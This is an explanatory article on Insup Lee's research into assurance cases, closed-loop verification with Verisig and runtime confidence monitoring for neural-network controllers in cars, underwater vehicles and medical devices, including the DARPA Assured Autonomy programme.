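# Insup Lee on assurance cases for learning-enabled cyber-physical systems

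## Insup Lee and the problem of assuring machines that learn

Insup Lee is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, where he holds the Cecilia Fitler Moore chair and directs the PRECISE Center, an embedded computing research group he co-founded in 2008. He has spent most of his career on software that lives depend on. The University of Pennsylvania's *Short Biography* lists among his interests real-time systems, in which a correct answer that comes too late counts as a failure, and runtime verification, which means checking a program against formal rules while it runs. His work on runtime monitoring won the Runtime Verification conference's Test-of-Time award in 2019. His biography on the IEEE Computer Society's *Keynote Speakers* page also lists software certification. Lee has worked on medical devices as well. *MCPS* (Lee, 2019), a talk on the history of medical cyber-physical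 systems, began with a June 2005 workshop in Philadelphia, supported by the Food and Drug Administration, where a hundred researchers, clinicians, company engineers and officials met to set national research needs for device software. More recently, he has studied what happens to this kind of safety engineering when part of the machine is a neural network.

### A car that steers by neural network

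A cyber-physical system is one in which software senses and acts on the physical world, such as a car or an infusion pump. To make a car keep itself in its lane, engineers could write the steering software by hand, with rules for finding the painted lines in a camera image and turning the wheel to match. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS* describes another method, which is to collect a stream of road images, record what a human driver did at each moment, and train a neural network to produce the driver's actions from the images. This is much easier than writing the rules by hand. The network is a learning-enabled component, a part of the system that got its behaviour from data.

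The procedure gives no assurance about roads unlike the recorded ones. If the recordings come from dry summer motorways and the car is driven in sleet, the data the component receives in use differ from the data it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. *Monitor and Recover* (2025), a position paper by Vivian Lin and Lee, points out that the resulting errors can compound once the network is part of a physical machine. For example, a slightly wrong steering angle carries the car towards the edge of the lane, where human drivers seldom go, so the next image is even less like the training images than the last.

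Safety engineers commonly set out their reasons for trusting a machine in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for the American military research agency DARPA, defined it as a "chain of reasoning to establish a claim with given evidence". For the car's brakes, a claim might be that the car stops within 40 metres from a certain speed on dry asphalt, and the evidence is a set of track tests. The argument is that these tests also support the claim for untested stops, because braking distance varies smoothly with speed and load, so a few hundred trials cover the range. For the steering network, the claim is easy to state (the car stays in its lane) and evidence is easy to collect (thousands of kilometres without a departure). But the argument is missing,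 because there is no comparable reason why good steering on one set of images should carry over to the next.

### Why conventional certification fits badly

Regulators require more than a plausible argument to certify a system. Collins Aerospace explains on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, a site for the results of a DARPA programme, that civil aviation processes expect developers to specify a component's correct behaviour completely, and to verify it, before operation. No such specification exists for a steering network. An engineer can write down what a brake controller must do at each pedal position, but nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a lane bending to the left, which is largely why the network is needed. The recorded examples serve as the specification instead, and they cover a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A greyscale picture of only 64 by 64 pixels, with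 256 shades for each pixel, has 256 to the power of 4,096 possible values, a number with 9,865 digits.

The dependence on data causes a separate problem. With patience, a reviewer can work out what a conventional controller will do by reading its code. A neural network's code is a short piece of arithmetic that is the same whether the network drives well or badly. How well it drives depends on a great many numerical weights, which change with a new training run. DARPA's programme page, *Assured Autonomy*, notes that current assurance methods assume a system stops learning once it is in service, and that the standards behind them were developed mainly for machines with a human in the loop.

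Testing is unlikely to make up for all this. Neema cited a RAND Corporation estimate that conventional testing of autonomous vehicles would take 11 billion miles and 500 years, and cost $6 billion. Even then, the evidence would cover only one version of the software. Strictly speaking, testing would have to start over each time the network was retrained.

The difficulty remains. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at Penn, identifies a gap in each available method. Testing gives no formal guarantee and lacks good measures of coverage. Formal verification gives guarantees, but it scales poorly and often cannot handle properties that depend on the meaning of an image. Monitoring during operation is limited by the lack of ground truth, since the car has no independent record of where the lane is. The report calls for new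 forms of certification for systems in which perception and control are deeply intertwined, such as an autopilot that flies from camera images. Lee was one of several dozen participants, and the report presents the views of the working groups, not his in particular.

### Lee's own statement of the problem

Lee gave a talk titled *Toward High-Assurance Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* in Osaka on 30 June 2024, at the 10th Annual International Conference on Smart Computing. In the abstract, he blamed the difficulty of giving guarantees on "our current lack of understanding of when and how machine learning works". For the steering car, engineers who knew when the network works could write its working range into the assurance case as a condition, and if they knew how it works, they could argue from the mechanism, as they do for the brakes.

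Lee then said that researchers, impressed by experimental results, had quickly put learning into the loop between perception and action anyway, even in driverless cars and aerial vehicles, where the safety requirements are very high. He cited Tesla and drone crashes and an Uber car that ran a red light, and warned that such public failures may make people lose trust in autonomy. This warning is the weakest part, since it rests on a few well-known incidents and no measurement of trust, so Lee's "may" is appropriate. The rest is hard to dispute, and he is not alone in saying it. The web page of his DARPA project has the same diagnosis in almost the same words.

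Lee made a similar point in 2020, when he took charge of a $6 million Defense Department grant to make learned models robust to attack. He described existing systems as "easily compromised by even small anomalies", The Daily Pennsylvanian reported in *Penn Engineering receives $6 million Department of Defense grant for AI research* (2020). The PRECISE Center argues on a page about safe AI that 99% reliability may be enough for many uses, but not where lives depend on the result. A neural network that processes a car's camera images at 30 frames a second and errs on one frame in a hundred makes an error about every three seconds on average. Whether that is dangerous depends on the rest of the car. One bad frame may have no effect, while several in a row on a bend may send the car off the road. The network's accuracy alone therefore shows very little about the car's safety, and the assurance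 case has to cover the whole machine.

### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

DARPA (2017) announced a research programme on this problem, Assured Autonomy, on 16 August 2017, with Sandeep Neema as its manager. Its central idea was continual assurance. DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a summary from the Pentagon's test and evaluation office, defines this as assurance of safety and correct function that developers provide only provisionally at design time, then monitor, update and evaluate during operation as the system and its surroundings change. This differs from a certificate that an authority issues once. The case for the steering car, for example, might hold at noon but no longer hold an hour later in fog.

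Neema's briefing divided the programme into four technical areas. Design for Assurance covered models, verification, simulation and ways of generating monitors automatically. Assurance Monitoring and Control covered learning methods that respect safety limits and monitors that enforce those limits or detect distribution shift. Dynamic Assurance was to produce assurance cases that a computer can re-evaluate while the vehicle is moving. Integration and Experimentation Platforms, reserved for a separate group of contractors, was to supply the test vehicles and the problems to try the tools on. Conditional evidence, Neema's term, linked the areas and is best read as evidence that counts only while certain conditions hold. The design teams would produce it and might also pass on the assumptions behind it. The monitoring teams would watch those assumptions, and the results would go into the assurance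 case.

The schedule ran from May 2018 to April 2022, in phases of 18, 15 and 15 months. Neema also gave numerical targets, which he marked as illustrative. Verification at the time could handle systems with about ten dimensions (roughly, the quantities needed to describe the system at one instant, such as position and speed) and no learned components. The target for the last phase was 100 dimensions and four to six highly complex learned components. The computing overhead of monitoring was to fall from 50% in the first phase to 10% in the last, while the assurance case was to grow from 10 items of conditional evidence to 1,000. DARPA hoped to replace most of the test driving, so physical trials, then between 10,000 and 100,000 per system, were to fall to a thousandth of that number.

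### The Penn project

Lee was principal investigator of one of the programme's projects, the PRECISE Center's *Integrated Static and Dynamic Approaches to High-Assurance for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. The other faculty members were Rajeev Alur, Manfred Morari, George Pappas, Oleg Sokolsky and James Weimer at Penn, and Nicola Bezzo at the University of Virginia. The team divided the work between design-time analysis, which yields a safety guarantee under assumptions about the vehicle's environment and operating scenarios, and run-time monitoring, which helps to ensure that those assumptions hold.

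The design-time work proves that the system stays safe if the assumptions A hold, and the run-time work checks whether they do. For the steering car, suppose that the designers use two networks, one that estimates the car's position in the lane from the image and another that turns the estimate into a steering angle. They might then prove that the wheels never cross the line, provided that the car starts within 30 centimetres of the lane's centre, that speed and tyre grip stay within certain ranges, and that the position estimate is never wrong by more than 15 centimetres. (The figures are invented for illustration.) The speedometer shows whether the speed is in range, and wheel slip gives a fair idea of the grip. The bound on the position error is much harder to check, because that requires knowing the car's true position, which is what the camera was meant to find. A monitor has to rely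 on indirect signs, such as whether successive estimates fit the car's known motion. These signs give a degree of confidence in the assumption, and several such degrees must then be combined into one.

Because the guarantee is conditional, it lapses if an assumption fails, but the car is not necessarily in danger. In light fog, for example, the position error may exceed its bound while the car stays well within its lane. The monitors also cover only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. If the proof assumes that the tyres are intact but no one lists that assumption, every monitor can report normal conditions during a blowout.

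On the design side, the project produced Verisig, a tool for verifying closed loops that contain neural network controllers. It also developed a method that analyses networks using semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. The method replaces the network's nonlinear functions with quadratic inequalities that they always satisfy, then checks whether anything that obeys the inequalities could violate the safety property. Because the inequalities also allow behaviour that the real network never shows, a safe network can fail the check, but a pass proves that the property holds. The team reported that the method was less conservative than comparable ones and cut computational complexity tenfold.

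Another tool, SPECTRL, helps with the missing specification. A designer states a task, such as reaching a target while avoiding an obstacle, in a language derived from temporal logic. A compiler turns the statement into a monitor that tracks progress and gives partial credit for subtasks, and reinforcement learning uses that credit to train a controller. SPECTRL solved several control tasks with a probability of at least 94%, which is a good result for training but a poor one for certification. It also helps only where the designer can state the task in terms of positions and obstacles, so it can't be used to specify what a lane looks like.

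The run-time side included estimates of how far to trust a classifier when the data have shifted, statistical monitors for the assumptions behind the training data, and online reachability analysis, which approximates the set of states the vehicle could reach next so that it can replan its mission. The reachability analysis required heavy computation, so the team set out to approximate it with a deep neural network. The safety argument would then depend on a second learned component, which would itself need assurance. To connect the two sides, the project worked on new argument patterns for assurance cases and on ways of feeding evidence from operation into them.

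### What became of the programme

The first phase had ended by January 2020 with demonstrations on air, land and underwater vehicles. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a small aircraft that detected an obstacle while taxiing and steered around it, and stopped when its camera feed was noisy or obscured. Penn and Vanderbilt worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that inspected infrastructure on the seafloor without a prior map. According to DARPA, the learned component combined what would typically be several missions into one and cut time and energy "significantly". The agency gave no failure rates and described Vanderbilt's tools in much more detail than Penn's, so its account gives little evidence of how well Penn's guarantees held at sea. Neema said that important work remained before the technologies would be eligible for deployment.

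DOT&E still listed the programme in May 2022, just after its original schedule ended, and the Tools Portal hosts its software publicly. DARPA meanwhile took a different approach in its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme, which seeks trustworthy autonomy through the design of the learner. ExecutiveGov named Neema as the programme's manager at the call for proposals. DARPA (2023) described the approach as integrating neural learning with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit symbols and rules.

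Lee has continued to work on monitoring, but his emphasis has changed. The Penn project treated detecting shifted data as one of its main run-time tasks. In April 2025, Lin and Lee argued in *Monitor and Recover* that research should turn from detecting distribution shift to monitoring safety itself. They also argued that a system should try to recover from a shift, whereas many existing methods have the learned component abstain.

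## Assurance cases for systems with neural networks

Lee's group developed its approach to assurance cases on medical devices, years before applying it to cars. In 2010 it built a case for pacemaker software, which Jee, Lee and Sokolsky describe in *Assurance Cases in Model-Driven Development of the Pacemaker Software*. It then turned to infusion pumps, which feed a drug into a patient's body at a set rate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew of numerous adverse events involving the pumps, some of them fatal, and software defects had contributed to many, according to *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software* (Kim, Ayoub and colleagues, 2011), which three FDA researchers co-wrote. Approval at the time depended mostly on showing that the manufacturer had followed a sound process. Ayoub, Kim and colleagues (2012) objected in *Assurance Cases for Model-based Development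 of Medical Devices* that this is necessary but not sufficient, because nobody directly evaluates the product.

Kim and colleagues started from an FDA reference model of a pump that lets patients press a button for an extra dose of painkiller. They translated the model by hand into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. They then used a model checker to prove that it met the FDA's safety requirements, for example that the pump gives no extra dose while an alarm is on. A second tool generated C code from the verified model. The team added code to connect it to the hardware, ran it on a real pump and compared the pump's behaviour with the model's on the same inputs.

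Some requirements did not fit this scheme. For example, the power-on self-test had to finish within a set time, but the model did not include the tests themselves. The team therefore took the requirement to mean that the pump raises an alarm if time runs out, which the model could represent.

In *A Safety Case Pattern for Model-Based Development Approach* (2012), Ayoub, Kim and colleagues turned this experience into a pattern, a reusable template for an argument. The pattern argues that the software is safe because the model meets the requirements, the step from model to code is trustworthy, and the finished implementation passes validation. The FDA had already recommended, in April 2010, that pump manufacturers submit their safety information as an assurance case.

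In 2014 Weimer, Sokolsky, Bezzo and Lee stated the core of the argument more generally, as a claim that the model is safe and a claim that it matches the real system. If the model includes everything the real system can do, and nothing in the model is unsafe, then the real system is safe. Without the second claim, the proof applies only to the model. The match was fairly easy to defend for the pump's software, because a tool had generated the code from the model. It is harder to defend for a car, because the model has to include tyres, walls and reflections, which are not generated from a model.

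### Two patterns for a system with a network

Kaur, Ivanov and colleagues, including Lee, extended this structure to learning-enabled components in *Assurance Case Patterns for Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), with funding from the DARPA programme. They drew their cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most widely used graphical notation for assurance cases. A rectangle is a claim, a parallelogram is the argument that breaks a claim into smaller ones, and a circle is evidence. A rounded rectangle gives context, and an oval marked "A" is an assumption. A rectangle with a diamond at the bottom is an undeveloped claim, which the argument needs but nothing yet supports.

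Both of their patterns keep the claim about model validity but differ in how they show that the model is safe. The holistic pattern analyses the network N together with P, the model of everything else, and shows directly that the combination satisfies the safety property S. The modular pattern uses a property φ of the network, for example that its output stays within certain bounds, and shows that P combined with any network that has φ satisfies S. A separate argument shows that N has φ.

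The holistic pattern needs no specification of the network, only a requirement on the whole machine, such as staying clear of the walls, which engineers can write. However, a tool has to analyse the actual network in a loop with the actual dynamics. The modular pattern makes the analysis much easier but requires the missing specification, since somebody has to choose φ.

### The car in the hallway

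The holistic example is an F1/10 car, a small autonomous racing car, driving through an empty hallway at constant throttle. Its LiDAR measures distances to the walls with laser rays, and a small neural network turns these distances into steering commands. The top claim is that, from every starting position in a given set, the car's distance from the walls stays greater than zero throughout the run.

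The two familiar claims appear below it. The first is the same statement about the model, supported by a result from the verification tool Verisig. The second is that the model is valid, which Kaur and colleagues argue separately for the car's motion and its sensor. For the motion, they use a standard "bicycle" model, which they note is known to work for front-steering cars at low speed, such as this one. For the sensor, they assume noiseless LiDAR in a hallway of known shape. They add that validating such sensor models is hard in general, because real surroundings are complex and uncertain.

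Verisig does closed-loop verification, which checks mathematically that a model of the controller, machine and sensors together can never reach an unsafe state under stated assumptions. Tools already existed for hybrid systems, which combine smooth change, governed by differential equations, with sudden switches between modes. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Verisig* how to rewrite a neural network as a hybrid system so that these tools could handle it.

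The method works for networks whose neurons apply the sigmoid, the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), or the closely related tanh. The sigmoid satisfies the differential equation dσ/dx = σ(1 − σ). For a fixed input x, the function g(t) = σ(tx) therefore starts at 0.5 when t = 0, changes at the rate x·g·(1 − g), and reaches σ(x) at t = 1. For x = 2, it climbs from 0.5 to about 0.88. The tool can therefore compute a neuron's output by running a differential equation for one unit of artificial time. All the neurons in a layer run at once, and then the system switches mode and passes weighted sums of their outputs to the next layer. This translates a network with L layers of N neurons exactly into a hybrid system with L + 1 modes and 2N variables.

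The next step is approximate. Verisig combines the network's hybrid system with the machine's and passes the result to an older tool, Flow*, which computes an enclosure containing every state the system could reach from a set of initial states. If the enclosure contains no unsafe states, the model is safe. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the enclosure also contains states the system can't reach. The usual remedy is to split the initial set into smaller pieces and verify each one separately.

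Ivanov and colleagues tried this on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They used Verisig to check whether the car always reaches the top with a score of at least 90. Verisig proved this for 12 of the 13 pieces of the starting range, taking between 8 and 24 minutes for each. It failed on the remaining piece, where the team then found a starting point from which the car scored only 88. The usual test, an average over random trials, could easily have missed that. In a second experiment, Verisig proved that a simulated quadrotor with six state variables stays within 0.32 metres of its planned path.

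### The racing car in practice

The Verisig result in the hallway case comes from *Case Study*, in which Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tested the method's limits and then drove the real car. A full scan from the car's LiDAR has 1,081 rays, but they trained networks that read only 21, 41 or 61 of them, with two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. They tried to prove that the car, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range, stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one turn.

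Verisig verified seven of the twelve 21-ray networks. With 41 rays it handled only the smaller network, and even there the team had to stop two of the 100 pieces after 24 hours. With 61 rays it verified nothing. The team put the limit at around 40 rays, which is slightly generous. The network took only about a tenth of the computing time, and most of the work came from the walls. When the car's position is uncertain, a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls and the tool has to follow both possibilities, so the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of rays.

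The team then ran each 21-ray network ten times in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then with the hallway unaltered. The table groups Ivanov and colleagues' results by verification outcome.

| Verification result | Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unmodified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verified in 0.5 cm pieces | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
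| Verified only in 0.2 cm pieces | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Not verified | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Tool crashed | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With two networks that had been proved safe, 18 of 20 runs ended in a collision with the wall. When a ray bounces off a shiny surface, the sensor reads as if there were nothing in that direction, and the model did not include such rays. The assurance case's claim about the model still held, but itsאclaim that the sensor model was accurate was false.

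The authors conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the hallway resembles the model, but their counts don't really show this. With the surfaces covered, verified networks were safe in 64 of 70 runs and the others in 45 of 50, practically the same rate. Those runs do support the model itself, which predicted the car's behaviour fairly well when few rays went astray.

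Ease of verification seems more informative. The networks that Verisig could handle in larger pieces also coped with reflections, and the team suggests that a network needing smaller pieces is more sensitive to small changes in its input. This is plausible, but all five of the easy networks came from one training algorithm and all six of the difficult ones from another, so results from twelve networks can't confirm it. The team reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the turn, but could not train a network that withstood the fault. Penn researchers later reused one of these 21-ray controllers, with missing and noisy rays, to test runtime monitors in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025).

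### Emergency braking from camera images

If 61 distances are too many, so are the pixels of a camera image, so Kaur and colleagues used the modular pattern for their other example. In it, a car drives along a desert highway towards a stationary car. The moving car's emergency brake relies on radar for obstacles up to 30 metres away and, beyond that, only on a neural network that reads colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels. A car braking hard from 100 km/h, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 48 metres to stop, so a brake triggered only by the radar would act too late.

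The top claim is that if the cars start further apart than the braking distance, they never touch. The case doesn't develop the claim that the model matches reality, but Kaur and colleagues say one could argue for it part by part, as in the hallway case. They also assume that only the position of the stationary car varies, which leaves out fog, glare and other things on the road.

For the claim about the model, they choose as φ the property that the network never misclassifies the stationary car. They then need to show that a car with such a detector doesn't crash. For evidence, they use Breach, a falsification tool that searches simulations for a crash. Unlike a Verisig result, a search that finds no crash supports the claim without proving it.

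It remains to show that the real network has φ. Nobody can search all possible images, so the argument uses a simplified stand-in for the network with just two inputs, the coordinates of the stationary car. Engineers sample positions, collect those that the stand-in gets wrong, turn them back into images and test the real network on them. Three claims have to hold for this to work:

- The sampling covers the possible positions well enough. Coverage figures could support this.
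- The real network classifies all the suspect images correctly. Tests can show this.
- The real network makes no mistakes outside the suspect images. This claim is undeveloped, because no available technique gives evidence for it.

The argument depends on the last claim. Without it, the tests cover only the images that happened to look suspicious. The chosen φ is also much stronger than safety requires, since a single missed frame violates it even if the network detects the car in the next one. A weaker φ, such as never missing the car for half a second, would be easier to believe but harder to analyse.

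Kaur and colleagues call the two assurance cases "no more than illustrations" and say they are not trying to convince anyone that either system is safe. They wanted to see which existing tools could supply evidence, and they intend the undeveloped claims to show which tools still need to be built.

### What verification tools can handle in 2026

Closed-loop verification has improved since then, though mostly on small problems. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, still call scalability the central obstacle. They tested a new tool, CLIPPER, and five others on 12 problems from an annual competition, with 2 to 12 state variables and networks of up to about 500 neurons. The specification is true in eight of the problems, and CLIPPER certified six of those, one in half a second. No tool solved the other two, a quadrotor problem with 12 variables and a spacecraft docking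 problem with four. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's 2026 edition, which had four entrants, not including Verisig.

The controllers in these problems mostly read a few quantities such as position and speed, so success on them is little evidence of success on a scan with 1,081 rays. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that few studies handle camera images directly, because images are unstructured and have so many dimensions.

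Some researchers now avoid this problem by replacing the camera with a learned model that generates an image from the state of the system. Akinwande and colleagues applied CLIPPER to an emergency braking system in which a generative network produces the image from the distance to the obstacle. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also uses such a model for verification. The holistic pattern can therefore be applied to the braking problem, which was not possible in 2020. But the claim of model validity now has to include the claim that the generated images cover what a real camera would see, which is about as hard to support as the undeveloped claim it replaces.

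### An artificial pancreas, and the regulators

Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) at the University of Virginia brought the modular pattern back to medicine in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*. They built a case for an artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and doses insulin automatically. The case claims that dosing is safe if the glucose predictions are accurate, and that the network making the predictions is good enough. They concentrated on the network and assumed that others had examined the dosing.

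Their network had only 22 neurons and predicted simulated patients' glucose 30 minutes ahead. It did very well by the usual measure, with a typical error of 3.03 mg/dL against an allowed 12. The team then expressed physiological facts as formal properties, for example that a large enough meal raises glucose, and used a verifier to check the network against them. The network violated every property, so low average error evidently doesn't mean a network has learned how the body works.

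The team next narrowed the input ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some properties passed. One of these properties was that glucose ends above 200 after a certain meal. It held when the patient's glucose started at exactly 180 but failed when it could start anywhere from 180 to 183, so the proof is of very little use to a patient.

Regulators have accepted assurance cases more readily than neural networks. The FDA repeated its advice on pumps in 2014, and the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts assurance cases for some aviation systems. By 2022 four artificial pancreas systems were on the market with FDA approval, a European mark or both, and Bagheri and colleagues say all four use some form of data-driven algorithm. The one they describe predicts glucose with simple linear regression, a model that a reviewer can read in full.

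Around 2022, Goodloe of NASA wrote in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that civil aviation had no regulatory guidance for AI whose behaviour is unpredictable at certification, though committees were drafting standards. Goodloe advised building the learned systems, such as collision avoidance, for which engineers can write a checkable specification, and treating perception as a research problem.

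### The objection that a case rationalises

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they can begin with that conclusion and look for whatever supports it. The work above shows how easily this could happen, even with honest authors. The pump team replaced a requirement it couldn't check with one it could, and the pancreas team changed its properties until they passed. Both teams reported what they had done, but a manufacturer with a deadline might not report such changes.

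One argument for assurance cases is that their structure makes gaps visible in a way that a process checklist does not. A diamond marks each undeveloped claim, so a regulator can ask about it. Lee's group has also proposed a systematic way to find safety gaps in a finished case, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *assurance cases* page.

This reply is only partly convincing. In the hallway case, a critical reader can find the assumption of noiseless LiDAR, doubt it and test it, which is an advantage over simply asserting that the system is safe. But the racing car study had recorded crashes from reflected rays the year before, and the case's sensor claim still depends on that assumption. Kaur and colleagues had said that they were not looking for such deficits, so this criticism does not accuse them of bad faith. The example does show that a diamond appears in an assurance case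 only if an author decides to draw it.

A better safeguard is evidence that the author doesn't select. The PRECISE Center points out that some evidence about a system's surroundings only becomes available once the system is in use, and Kaur and colleagues name runtime monitoring as a natural extension of their patterns. On the racing car, a monitor could check at every scan whether the measured distances are consistent with the walls of a hallway, and mark the sensor claim as unsupported when they are not.

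## Measuring confidence in the assumptions during operation

A monitor that marks a claim as unsupported helps only if the machine responds. The usual arrangement is runtime assurance, in which a monitor that detects a problem triggers a switch to a simpler backup controller, a recovery manoeuvre or human intervention. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an aircraft that taxis by camera. A neural network estimates where the centreline is, while separate monitors estimate it from satellite positioning, inertial sensors and conventional image processing. The aircraft continues, slows down or halts depending on the monitors' results. The engineers deliberately installed a network trained only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups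 that are easier to verify than the network. Halting is a much easier backup on an empty runway than in the fast lane of a motorway.

### From checking programs to checking assumptions

Lee's work on monitors began with ordinary software. In *Runtime Assurance Based On Formal Specifications*, Lee, Kannan and colleagues (1999) presented the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) framework, which checks a program's current execution against formal requirements. They argued that verification shows that a design is correct, not that its implementation is, and that testing covers an implementation only partly.

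MaC separates the definitions of events in a program from the rules about those events. For an infusion pump, a programmer might define "alarm on" as the moment a certain variable becomes true, and a separate rule might forbid any extra dose between "alarm on" and "alarm off". If the code changes, only the definition needs updating. Lee received the Test-of-Time award for a 2001 paper on the framework's tool for Java programs, according to RV's *Test of Time Award* (2019).

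In *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework*, Kannan, Kim and colleagues (2019) are fairly critical of their original vision for the framework. They concede that discovering a safety violation during a mission does not improve safety, because it may be too late to react. Human operators may also be too slow, or may not understand the situation well enough to choose an action. The team had therefore let monitors change the running system directly, and used this to switch to a trusted backup controller when the system reached the edge of its safe range.

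Kannan and colleagues also recommend predicting violations and monitoring the assumptions behind a proof. When an assumption fails, there is rarely time to prove the guarantee again, since Verisig can take many minutes on even a small problem.

### Confidence composition, step by step

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021), which Lee co-authored, turns this idea into a method that produces a running estimate of the probability that the proof still applies.

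Engineers start by verifying the system under explicit assumptions. They divide the range of starting states and model parameters into small boxes and run the verifier on each one. The boxes that pass together form the verification assumption. Nobody can monitor such a set as a whole, so the engineers split it into parts that a monitor can handle and join the parts with a logical formula, such as "A1 and A2" or, for two redundant sensors, "A1 or A2".

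Each part then gets a monitor that states a probability between 0 and 1. Raw monitor outputs tend to be badly calibrated, so the engineers correct them using recorded runs in which they know whether the assumption held. The correction, called Platt scaling, replaces an output m with

m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(c · log(m / (1 − m)) + d)),

where c and d are constants fitted to the recordings. A weight in the fitting can penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence.

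The expected calibration error is the average gap between the confidence a monitor outputs and how often the assumption holds when it outputs that confidence. If a monitor outputs 0.8, the gap is 0.1 whether the assumption holds 70% or 90% of the time. These cases differ greatly for safety, because the first may lead to a missed alarm and the second only to a false one. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore introduce the conservative calibration error, the largest amount by which the monitor's confidence exceeds the actual frequency, which is zero or less when the monitor is never overconfident.

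The last step combines the monitors' outputs. If both assumptions must hold and they are independent, the natural choice is to multiply the outputs. Suppose the monitors report 0.9 and 0.8, which gives 0.72, and each has a maximum calibration error of 0.05, meaning that no value it reports is off by more than 0.05. The theorem then guarantees only that both assumptions hold with probability at least (0.72 − 0.05)², or about 0.45.

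The guarantee is much lower because the proof uses only the product. Since neither factor can exceed 1, a product of 0.72 means that each is at least 0.72, and the proof has to allow for that lowest value in both. Using the two readings themselves would raise the guarantee to 0.85 × 0.75, or about 0.64, if the assumptions are independent. Even without that independence, both assumptions hold with probability at least 0.85 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.60, provided that each monitor's accuracy doesn't depend on the other's reading.

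What an operator wants to know is whether the machine will stay safe, and the assumptions are only a stand-in for that. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the combined monitor's expected calibration error, measured against actual safety, is at most e1 + e2 + e3:

- e1 limits the chance that a run of the real system is safe even though the model could not have produced it.
- e2 limits the chance that a run of the model is safe even though it breaks the assumptions.
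- e3 is the combined monitor's expected calibration error for the assumptions themselves.

The method treats a failed assumption as a forecast of an accident. If an assumption fails and the machine stays safe, the forecast was too pessimistic, so the method counts the run as an error. The sum leaves out the opposite error, an accident while every assumption holds, because the verification rules it out as long as the list of assumptions is complete.

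The bound on the conservative error is simpler. If the combined monitor overstates the chance that the assumptions hold by at most some amount, it overstates the chance of safety by at most the same amount. The bound does not involve e1 or e2, since unexpected safety can only make the monitor's estimate more conservative than necessary.

### Two experiments

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method in simulation on two systems with neural network controllers. One was Mountain Car, the underpowered car from the Verisig experiments, which now had to reach the hilltop within 110 steps. They had verified its controller for the gentler of two hills, but the simulator sometimes used the steeper one. The other was an underwater vehicle from the DARPA programme that follows a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. The vehicle started out heading towards the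 pipe and had to turn away sharply, but in a third of the runs, on average, a fin stuck and limited the turn.

In both cases, one monitor estimated whether the system's state lay in the verified range (for the car, its starting position and the sensor noise). The other checked whether the last few observations fitted the verified model of motion. Ruchkin and colleagues collected 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the vehicle. They calibrated the monitors on a random half of the data and tested them on the rest, repeating this 20 times. The table gives each method's average errors in predicting safety.

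| Method | Car, expected error | Car, conservative error | Vehicle, expected error | Vehicle, conservative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Product squared | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.239 | −0.044 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.188 | 0.417 |
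| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.079 | 0.143 |

On the car, the product roughly halved the expected error of either monitor. On the vehicle, it was no better calibrated than the state monitor, because the difference between 0.107 and 0.111 is far smaller than the variation between repetitions (0.03 to 0.04). The comparison also slightly favors the product, because the team calibrated each single monitor to its own assumption, not to safety. A car with a good starting position can still fail on a steep hill, so a single monitor calibrated directly to safety would have been a stronger baseline.

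Logistic regression did best overall, but it needs recordings of both monitors and both assumptions together. Multiplying the monitors' confidences lets each team build and calibrate its monitor separately, which matters when one company supplies the sonar and another the steering.

The squared product is meant to be cautious, because with perfectly calibrated monitors the theorem guarantees a probability at least that high. Squaring turns 0.8 into 0.64 and 0.5 into 0.25. On the vehicle, this removed the overconfidence but also lowered values that had been about right. The expected error, which counts understatement as fully as overstatement, therefore rose from 0.107 to 0.239.

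Squaring hardly helped on the car because the overconfident predictions were above 0.9, where squaring changes little (0.98 becomes 0.96). Squaring also doesn't change which moments rank as riskier, so an engineer who only needs an alarm could get the same alarms from the plain product by choosing a higher threshold.

### Whether the premises hold

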